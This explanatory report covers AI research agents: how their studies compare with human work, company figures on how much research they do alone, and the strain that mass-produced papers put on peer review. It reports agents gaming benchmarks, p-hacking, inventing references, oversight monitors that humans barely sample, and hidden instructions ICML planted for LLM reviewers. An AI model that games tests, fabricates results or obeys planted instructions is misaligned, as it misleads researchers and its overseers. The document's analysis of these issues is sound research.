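Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored each paper out of 10 without seeing who had written it. The Russian news article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores.

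| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on rigour is less certain than its size suggests. The judges were AI models that read only the text, and that kind of review had already worked badly at the agents' journal. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 set-ups of text-only LLM judges, and all of them failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. The score for matching claims to evidence is especially hard to reconcile with the finding that 68 per cent of null abstracts overclaimed. Judges that can't run the code may be rewarding papers for sounding careful, which LLMs do well.

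Two judges from the same family of models are also not fully independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and expert reviews of papers in Nature's family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of human reviewers.

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This partly supports Lu's point about scaffolds, since a well-designed process seems to have made the agents' work more careful, though there is no sign that it made the work more original.

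The agents' deficit on novelty looks small in these scores but much larger in a separate comparison, which covered only continual learning. This was the agents' most popular subject, and it concerns how to teach a model new material without making it forget the old. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers accepted by leading conferences. Of the human papers, 89 per cent introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 20 per cent of the agents' studies. Maier adds that 76 per cent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, against 11 per cent of the agents' studies. The agents mostly stopped after diagnosing a problem in a test they had built themselves.

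The comparison of 89 and 20 per cent is uneven because conferences select for new methods, and the human papers had passed that selection while the agents' studies had not. News reports have tended to present it as a comparison of all human and all agent research. The matched preprints are a fairer group, since people can post preprints without passing such a test, but the only measure of their novelty is the AI judges' score. The true gap is probably between the two results. The agents' limited budgets may also have pushed them towards small models and minor variations on existing tests.

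In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Many of them also ran on the same few models and overlooked the same things. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that better models will remove many of the coding errors, but that asking original questions "still depends on human researchers".

Other groups have got more out of large numbers of agents, though their results are harder to check. In Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone's *A Society of Researchers* (2026), 10,000 agents competed for computing time through grant applications, while a person acting as mayor allocated resources but assigned no tasks. One of the simulated laboratories reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, but the laboratories that tested the claim do not yet agree on it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*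 (2026) describes agents that wrote research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science within weeks. The researchers who ran them estimate that a full review would take months, but they think agents can already do much of the routine theoretical work in these areas. This is a more favourable conclusion than the shadow evaluation's. A formal proof gives an agent a clear test of success, which neither NeurIPS question did.

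### People with AI and AI with little help

Many scientists prefer sharing a study with an agent to handing it over entirely, and they tend to keep the early steps for themselves. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that people contributed more to the hypotheses and research design, and left more of the data analysis and writing to AI. This fits the shadow evaluation, where the agents ran experiments well but chose them badly. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that collaboration under human control is more reliable than full autonomy at every stage of research, from writing to peer review.

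These are observations of what people choose to do, and an experiment is better evidence of what works. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Hammar, Jansson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as a helper, and in others ChatGPT did the work with minimal human oversight.

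The teams that used ChatGPT as a helper did better than the teams it led, but no better than the teams without it, and they caught fewer major errors than the teams without it. This is consistent with Vaccaro's meta-analysis, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result also shows that human supervision can improve on what an AI system does by itself, even when the people would have done at least as well without the AI.

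The teams led by ChatGPT reproduced 37 per cent of the results they were given. Hammar and colleagues think even this rate could be useful where a human check would be too expensive to attempt. The researchers used a general-purpose chatbot, and a purpose-built research agent might do better. The task was to check finished studies, so the result is little evidence of who would choose better questions. On alphaXiv, agents audited studies by recomputing the headline numbers from saved output files. They reproduced every claim they tested, but the files came from other agents that had been set up to keep them in order.

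## How much research AI companies' agents do without help

AI companies hold the best records of what research agents do on real projects, because their own researchers use agents all day. AI research is also easier to measure than most sciences because the work happens on computers, many experiments return a result quickly, and the companies log what people ask agents to do and what the agents then do. Outsiders mostly see benchmark scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June 2026 that these scores cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements from their own records.

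### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman set the deadline for the intern in October 2025, along with a March 2028 deadline for an automated AI researcher.

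OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and did the measuring, and the definition sets no required success rate for the intern. The phrase "under human direction" also allows a lot of human involvement. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. eWeek rightly interprets this as how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Hours are a crude measure here too, because time spent on failed attempts counts as much as time spent on successful ones.

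### From 23 to 46 per cent

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete a task on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimates because researchers do not mark each task as a success or failure. For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes, estimated how long the tasks would have taken a person, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving those tasks out favours work with a clear right answer, which the most original research often lacks.

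Agents that succeed on 35 per cent of tasks can save much less than 35 per cent of the labour, because someone has to check their results. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would each take her six hours. She spends an hour checking each result and then does the 65 failed tasks herself. The checking takes 100 hours and the failed tasks take 390, so she works 490 hours instead of 600, a saving of 18 per cent. She would save more if the failed attempts left usable code, and less if she missed some of the errors. Such errors are common enough that agents often need close supervision even when they appear to have finished, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

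OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from a change in the tasks people delegate. For example, if agents completed 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 20 per cent of coding tasks, and monitoring grew from 5 to 43 per cent of the total, the overall completion rate would rise from 23 to 46 per cent even if the agents did not improve. A shift that large within seven months seems unlikely, so better models probably explain much of the rise. But OpenAI did report notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, the tasks agents do best.

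The next table combines figures from the November report, TechRadar and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the others are narrower tasks.

| Kind of work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
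| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Success falls by 11 points from the two-to-four-hour tasks to those twice as long, but by 54 points from the top of this table to the bottom.

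In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the data to estimate that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he raised their scores to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Similar data from Google give about nine minutes. On the benchmark tasks of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of about four hours.

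These figures are not strictly comparable. METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project may need a tenth of the time. Benchmarks also use tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. Naam is right that real work is messier, but because the success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer, a small error in the estimated rates would change his 16-minute figure a lot.

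### Where the ideas came from

Using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI sorts its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who chooses the questions, since stating a decision takes far less text than writing a program. OpenAI's description of its own practice is better evidence. The company says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

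For the November report, OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind two recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes the answers. Specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

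People may remember a shared idea as their own, so these accounts could understate what Codex contributed. Still, the accounts suggest that agents have started to contribute to hypotheses at the research frontier, much as ChatGPT did for Yaghi's crystals. The researchers still thought they were better at picking promising directions, though one had no confidence that this would last.

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI says its reporting does not signal an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. This system would be at King's Level 4 if it formed its own narrower questions, and at Level 3 if people kept supplying them.

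The November figures allow a rough check on the date. On tasks of four to eight hours, agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept rising at that rate, agents would succeed 90% of the time by early 2028. This trend rests on two data points and may partly reflect a change in the mix of tasks. Even if it holds, OpenAI would only have an agent that reliably does a day's work on a task that someone else has defined.

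### When Claude "leads"

Anthropic published its measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September. It rates work on another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, reports Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, which would require a system to identify a problem, decide what work it needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

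AL4 requires much less than King's Level 4, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent that gets a one-line request to speed up a data-loading program, and does most of the job, is leading in Anthropic's sense, even though it has not formed any scientific question.

Anthropic's 26 per cent and OpenAI's 46 per cent also measure different things. Anthropic estimates a share of all its research and development, whereas OpenAI reports the share of tasks given to agents that succeeded. If researchers delegated a tenth of their work and agents completed all of it, OpenAI's method would give 100 per cent and Anthropic's about 10. Anthropic also counts Claude as having led a task if it did most of the work, even if a person finished it.

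Anthropic says its own models assigned the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. If the models overrated the work equally throughout, they would have inflated February's figure as well as August's, so overrating alone cannot easily explain the rise. The August level is more doubtful because nearly two thirds of the work was rated AL3, and a slightly looser reading of "most of a task" would move much of it up to AL4. Staff could check this by rating a sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings.

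It is also unclear how closely people supervise the work Claude leads. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, so people can hardly be reading every step. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. These checks are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so whoever gave the agent its task has to catch any scientific mistakes.

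### Ten faults in a language model

Anthropic has also let agents run a whole line of alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* applied this approach to the problem of supervising models that are smarter than their supervisors. In August, the company gave its automated researchers ten faults to correct in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents had to find better ways to train a model after pre-training without making it less capable.

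Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten faults. An agent that tunes a method to one benchmark may raise the score without correcting the fault, so the researchers also tested the methods on benchmarks they had withheld from the agents and with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The best methods passed both checks and still worked on models more than four times as large as those the agents had experimented on.

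The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model began with an honesty score of 60 out of 100, the agents' method would raise it to 94 and the human researchers' method would raise it to 68.

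Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison. The agents improved their methods through repeated testing, while Anthropic describes the human side as ideas from experienced researchers. If those researchers never saw how their methods performed, they had no chance to fix them. A fairer trial would give people the same computing budget and number of attempts, or would score the agents' first ideas as well as their last.

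Anthropic's people also chose the ten faults and the measures of success, which puts the agents at King's Level 3. The result still matters for the autonomous-scientist picture, because the agents did well at forming hypotheses, testing them and deciding what to try next. The agents in the shadow evaluation did much worse on open questions, where they had no score to measure their progress.

### An outside check on the pace

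METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (a very uncertain figure) and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

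Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If METR is right, this is the strongest evidence so far for the tool picture, because a field has roughly doubled its pace, on one measure, while people still direct the work.

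The measure is limited to tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

Opinions from inside the companies add little evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and its framing. The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have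 its latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

Self-reported figures may be too low as well as too high. Companies have a reason to advertise progress if they want investors and to play it down if they fear regulation. METR found that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

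### How far the figures apply to other sciences

Much of what OpenAI's agents do has a close equivalent in biology or chemistry, where researchers also analyse data, write code, answer technical questions and watch equipment for faults. OpenAI's rates for these tasks are a reasonable first guess at what agents could do elsewhere, although its agents may benefit from working on the kind of software their developers know best.

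The alignment study's results are harder to apply to laboratory science, because its agents could try a method, get a score and try again. If each trial took an hour, 100 trials in a row would take about four days. The Chalmers robots grew yeast for 20 hours in each experiment, so 100 experiments in a row would take about 83 days, plus time to prepare plates. Agents also had trouble with work that needs no laboratory, completing only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

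A chemistry group could collect figures like OpenAI's by logging what its members ask agents to do and how often they have to step in. Judging success would be harder, because a faulty program usually fails within minutes or hours, while a poor choice of compound may look sensible until the group has spent months trying to make it.

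## Risks to the scientific literature from mass-produced research

When an agent gives a researcher a faulty result, she can check it before relying on it. Once the result is in a paper, checking it falls to people who never asked for the work, such as preprint moderators, peer reviewers and readers. AI has made papers much easier to write, but checking one properly still takes an expert hours. Papers that nobody has properly checked could therefore pile up in the literature.

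If AI remains a tool, each scientist writes more, but every paper still has authors who can review other people's work in return. If agents run whole studies, the number of papers depends on computing budgets instead of the number of scientists. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) puts the cost of an early paper by Sakana's AI Scientist at about $15. At that price, someone with $1,500 could produce 100 papers. Three reviews of each, at two hours a review, would take experts 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Reviewers would have to read the papers to find flaws like the shallow experiments and invented results in that early paper.

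The growth in submissions so far fits the tool picture better, though not conclusively. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, written for the preprint archive arXiv, Boboris (2026) reports a sharp rise in the number of papers each author submits per month. But someone who uploads papers written entirely by agents would also appear in these figures as an unusually productive author.

### More submissions than reviewers can read

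| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, month of September | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 2.0 times |
| NeurIPS | 9,122 (2021) | 30,709 (2026) | 3.4 times |
| International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 3.8 times |

The number of papers arXiv receives in September doubled between 2016 and 2024, then doubled again by 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado* (2026), between 150 and 300 volunteers moderate the archive, so even with 300, each would have to handle an average of more than four papers a day.

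AI is not the only cause of the shortage of reviewers. Machine learning was growing quickly before AI tools could do much research, as the chairs of ICLR point out. Newcomers join the field faster than they become qualified to review, and papers that take little effort to produce make the shortage worse. ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors and 17,886 reviewers, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would have had more than four papers to read. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, or 92 years of researchers' working time, and that three quarters of it went to papers the conference rejected. The total depends on their assumption that each review takes two hours.

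The usual response is to limit how much people can submit. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two new papers per calendar month, which it calls a stopgap. The first month was discouraging, with 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be that a paper counts only against the person who uploads it, as The Insider explains, so five co-authors can still post ten papers a month between them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If he is right, the cap could still help moderators considerably while barely changing the total number of papers.

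ICLR's 2027 rules limit each author to 20 papers, of which only one may have no author qualified to review. The 20-paper limit affects almost nobody, because fewer than 0.2 per cent of ICLR's authors exceeded it the year before. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rules, the one on reviewer qualifications blocked 3.6 per cent of submissions, 76 per cent of them from the newest authors, and saved about 4 per cent of reviewing time. A limit of two papers per lead author saved 24 per cent of reviewing time but kept about 6 per cent of the best papers from being reviewed.

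The simulation probably makes ICLR's rule look worse than it is, because it assumes that newcomers' papers are as good as everyone else's. ICLR's figures suggest they are weaker on average. About a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The conference rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though its chairs say that many papers in this group were excellent.

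Arbuzov and colleagues propose changing how reviewing works instead. In their scheme, an AI system first turns back papers with basic errors. Each submission also names one of its authors as a reader. These readers rank short summaries of the remaining papers, and only the finalists get full reviews. In the simulation, this took little more than half of today's expert time and accepted 95.5 per cent of the papers that ranked in the top 3 to 10 per cent, compared with 74 per cent now. Nobody has measured how well people judge papers from such summaries, so the researchers had to assume it. The scheme also suits the tool picture better than the autonomous one, because each submission requires about 3.4 hours of reading from its nominated author. That is reasonable for one paper, but someone who submitted 100 agent-written papers would have to read for 340 hours, and would either give up or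 hand the reading to another agent.

### Formulaic papers from open health data

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) records hundreds of facts about thousands of Americans, from diet to blood tests, and anyone can download the data. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found a surge of papers using these data to link one factor to one disease. Ide and Nakayama (2026) recount in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that about four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI-assisted workflows and paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale, contributed to the increase.

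*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes groups that build a grid of variables and look for any pair with a statistically significant link. This requires no hypothesis about health. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs. Even if none of the variables were related, about 250 pairs would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, and each could become a paper.

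The problem extends beyond one survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that used any of 36 health databases. They fitted a forecast to the counts from 2014 to 2022 and compared it with later counts. Nine databases had far more papers than forecast. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022. About half of the 2025 papers were in excess of the forecast. Genomics papers, used as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold.

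The titles also became more alike. Among papers on CDC WONDER, a collection of US public health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 to 69 per cent in three years, which makes a shared template likely. But Spick and colleagues did not check how many of the papers were wrong and could not tell which authors had used AI, so the 11,577 papers above the trend are not a count of bad papers.

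The publishers PLOS and Frontiers now refuse papers based on NHANES alone. This rule is easy to apply, but it penalises careful users of the survey along with careless ones, and a paper mill can switch to one of the other eight databases. Spick and colleagues fear that people who run open databases will become less willing to share them. They list several measures that genomics researchers adopted during a similar flood of unreliable results, including much stricter significance thresholds and registering studies in advance.

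### How many positive results are true

The arithmetic of testing shows why those measures matter. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1 per cent are true. Each test has 80 per cent power, meaning that it detects a real effect four times in five, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. The tests find 8 of the 10 true hypotheses. They also give a positive result for 5 per cent of the 990 false ones, or about 50. Only about 14 per cent of the positive results are true. If 10 per cent of the hypotheses had been true, the tests would have produced 80 true findings and 45 false ones, and 64 per cent of the positives would be true. In general, if a share π of the hypotheses is true:

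share of positives that are true = power × π / (power × π + error rate × (1 − π))

Cheap testing pushes science towards ideas that are unlikely to be true. A biologist who can run only ten experiments a year tests the ideas she has most reason to believe, while an agent that can test an idea for a few dollars can also test those with little in their favour. Suppose a field's best 100 ideas include 10 true ones, and the next 900 include only 9. If tests confirm 80 per cent of true ideas and 5 per cent of false ones, testing the best 100 gives 8 true findings and 4 or 5 false ones. Testing all 1,000 gives about 15 true findings and 49 false ones, so the share of findings that are true falls from 64 to 24 per cent.

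Scientists would then know nearly twice as many true things, provided that someone followed up all 64 positive results. If each result became a separate paper instead, readers could not tell the 15 true ones from the 49 false ones. An agent that was better than people at picking likely hypotheses would improve these figures, but there is little evidence that agents can do this, since large weights in the Chalmers yeast system did not reliably indicate true hypotheses.

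The table shows what happens to the 1 per cent case when researchers test the same 1,000 hypotheses in different ways.

| Method | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test each | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Smaller studies, with 20% power | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Three different analyses of each hypothesis, keeping any that succeeds | 10 | 141 | 7% |
| Error rate cut to 0.1%, same number of observations | 3 | 1 | 76% |
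| Positive results tested again on new data | 6 | 2 or 3 | 72% |

The second row covers studies that are too small, which the agents in the shadow evaluation often ran. The third row covers a simple form of p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. It assumes that the three analyses are independent. Bisht and colleagues warn that agents could p-hack far more often than people, because running another analysis takes them almost no effort.

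A stricter threshold removes nearly all the false findings but also loses most of the true ones. Researchers would need about 2.2 times as many observations to get the 8 true findings back. Replication takes less work, because only the 58 positive results need a second test. That test has to use new data, since repeating the analysis on the same data will reproduce a chance result exactly.

Even a correlation that replicates across health surveys can mislead. Age, income and smoking each influence many variables, so two variables may be correlated in every survey although neither causes the other. Single-factor papers are especially prone to mistaking such a correlation for a causal link because they leave out the other factors that could explain it.

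Preregistration means publicly recording a hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data. It prevents the extra attempts in the third row, though it does not make a hypothesis any more likely to be true. It also shows how many tests lie behind a result. If a team registers 1,000 hypotheses and confirms 58, readers can work out that chance alone would produce about 50, which they could not do if they came across the 58 results as separate papers.

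Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry where AI systems would have to record each hypothesis in a standard format before running a simulation or an automated experiment. Software could do this without extra human effort, so an omission would be deliberate. The registry would also preserve failures, which journals rarely publish. Bisht and colleagues cite a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed syntheses that chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did.

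The proposal depends on compliance, as Bisht and colleagues acknowledge. Clinical researchers preregister trials because they have to, and researchers in other fields have been slower to do so. A registry would also be least effective for analyses of public datasets, where mass-produced papers are most common. Anyone can have an agent search the data first and then register only the hypotheses that succeeded, and nobody could prove the order of events. A registry would work better for new measurements, because a dated entry can show that the hypothesis came before the data.

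### References to papers that do not exist

LLMs sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. These help researchers study errors in the literature because a cited paper either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors, so the team counted only the increase in failures since LLMs became common. They estimate that the four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

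A study in The Lancet, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), gives much lower figures. It found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers over about three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for a single month in one biomedical archive. Zhao and colleagues inferred their total from an unexplained increase, which could include some real works missing from the databases. The Lancet study counted only the fabrications it identified and probably missed some. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but the rise is clear. In the Lancet study, one biomedical paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

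Researchers who know LLMs well also make this mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-processing conferences, half of them from the most recent of the three. Most affected papers in Zhao and colleagues' data contain only a few invented references among real ones. This suggests that many authors accept an LLM's suggestions without checking each one, and that fraud by a few people cannot explain the whole rise.

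Existing checks miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of them got past arXiv's moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. A reviewer can detect an invented reference with a quick search, but mistakes in data or code are much harder to see, so they probably survive at least as often. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, organisers of a machine-learning conference inserted a flaw into a submission, and only one of 79 reviews identified it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that fluent prose no longer helps reviewers judge a paper.

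In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The rule relies on visible traces, such as false references or a chatbot's leftover remarks. An author can remove these with a reference checker and leave the rest of the paper unchecked.

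### AI-written reviews of AI-written papers

Overloaded reviewers also turn to LLMs. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that detection software classed more than 21 per cent of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated and another 39 per cent as edited or partly written by LLMs. These figures may be too high, because detectors often class human reviews polished by an LLM as AI-generated.

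In 2026, ICML's organisers tested the effect of LLM policies on peer review. They randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their writing. Both policies required reviewers to form their own judgements. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on the outcome. Acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent, and average scores differed by 0.01. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban and 91.5 per cent of the others reported using an LLM.

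This is good evidence that limited help from an LLM does little harm, because the two groups behaved very differently but reached nearly the same decisions. It is much weaker evidence about reviews in which an LLM makes the judgement, which neither policy allowed. Some reviewers probably let an LLM judge anyway, since 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use.

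Reviews written by LLMs are especially risky when an LLM also wrote the paper. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, three people who judge independently will catch it 66 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model that always agree will catch it only 30 per cent of the time, and possibly less if the same model wrote the paper, because it may overlook the mistake for the same reason it made it. Real AI reviewers do not always agree, but they repeat one another's criticisms far more often than people do.

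To catch reviewers using LLMs, ICML also hid instructions in the submissions for any LLM reading them to include certain phrases in its review, as Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* explains. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the organisers flagged about 1 per cent of reviews and rejected 497 papers by the reviewers responsible. The method probably missed many violations, since more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. Reviewers who know about the hidden instructions can also easily avoid being caught.

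ICLR (2025) instead requires authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use and holds them responsible for whatever the LLM produces. This is a sensible rule for honest users, but it probably won't reveal how much AI use there is, given how many ICML reviewers ignored an outright ban.

### Agents as checkers

A counterargument is that AI can check papers as easily as it writes them. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, for example, software did most of the matching and an LLM helped sort out the failures. A publisher could run a similar search on every manuscript before sending it to reviewers, and an editor would only have to look at the references that failed.

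AI can also improve peer reviews. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 ICLR 2025 reviews, in which an LLM sent some reviewers private comments on their drafts. Twenty-seven per cent of those who received comments revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative. In the experiment with the inserted flaw, GPT-4 could identify some flaws of the kind that nearly all the human reviewers had missed.

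Readers may come to depend on AI to sort through the literature. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says he can no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the most valuable ones, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. He also complains that many AI-written papers are hard for people to understand even when they are correct. A proof checker can confirm that a result is correct, but this doesn't make the paper easier to understand.

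Agents can go further and rerun the work. At the alphaXiv journal, running the code showed which criticisms overturned a study's conclusion, which reading the text had not done. Other evidence is mixed. Teams led by ChatGPT failed to reproduce most of the social science results they were given, and Bisht and colleagues point to two similar replication benchmarks on which agents' results contradict each other. Journals could make these checks easier by requiring authors to submit code and data that an agent can run. No publisher's results yet show how many errors the checks would catch or how many sound papers they would wrongly flag.

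The software that mines open datasets could also test the results. An agent that finds a link between a blood marker and a disease in NHANES could look for it in the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study within minutes, if that survey measured both. By the arithmetic above, a second test on new data would remove about 95 per cent of the false findings due to chance, while rerunning the original code would remove none.

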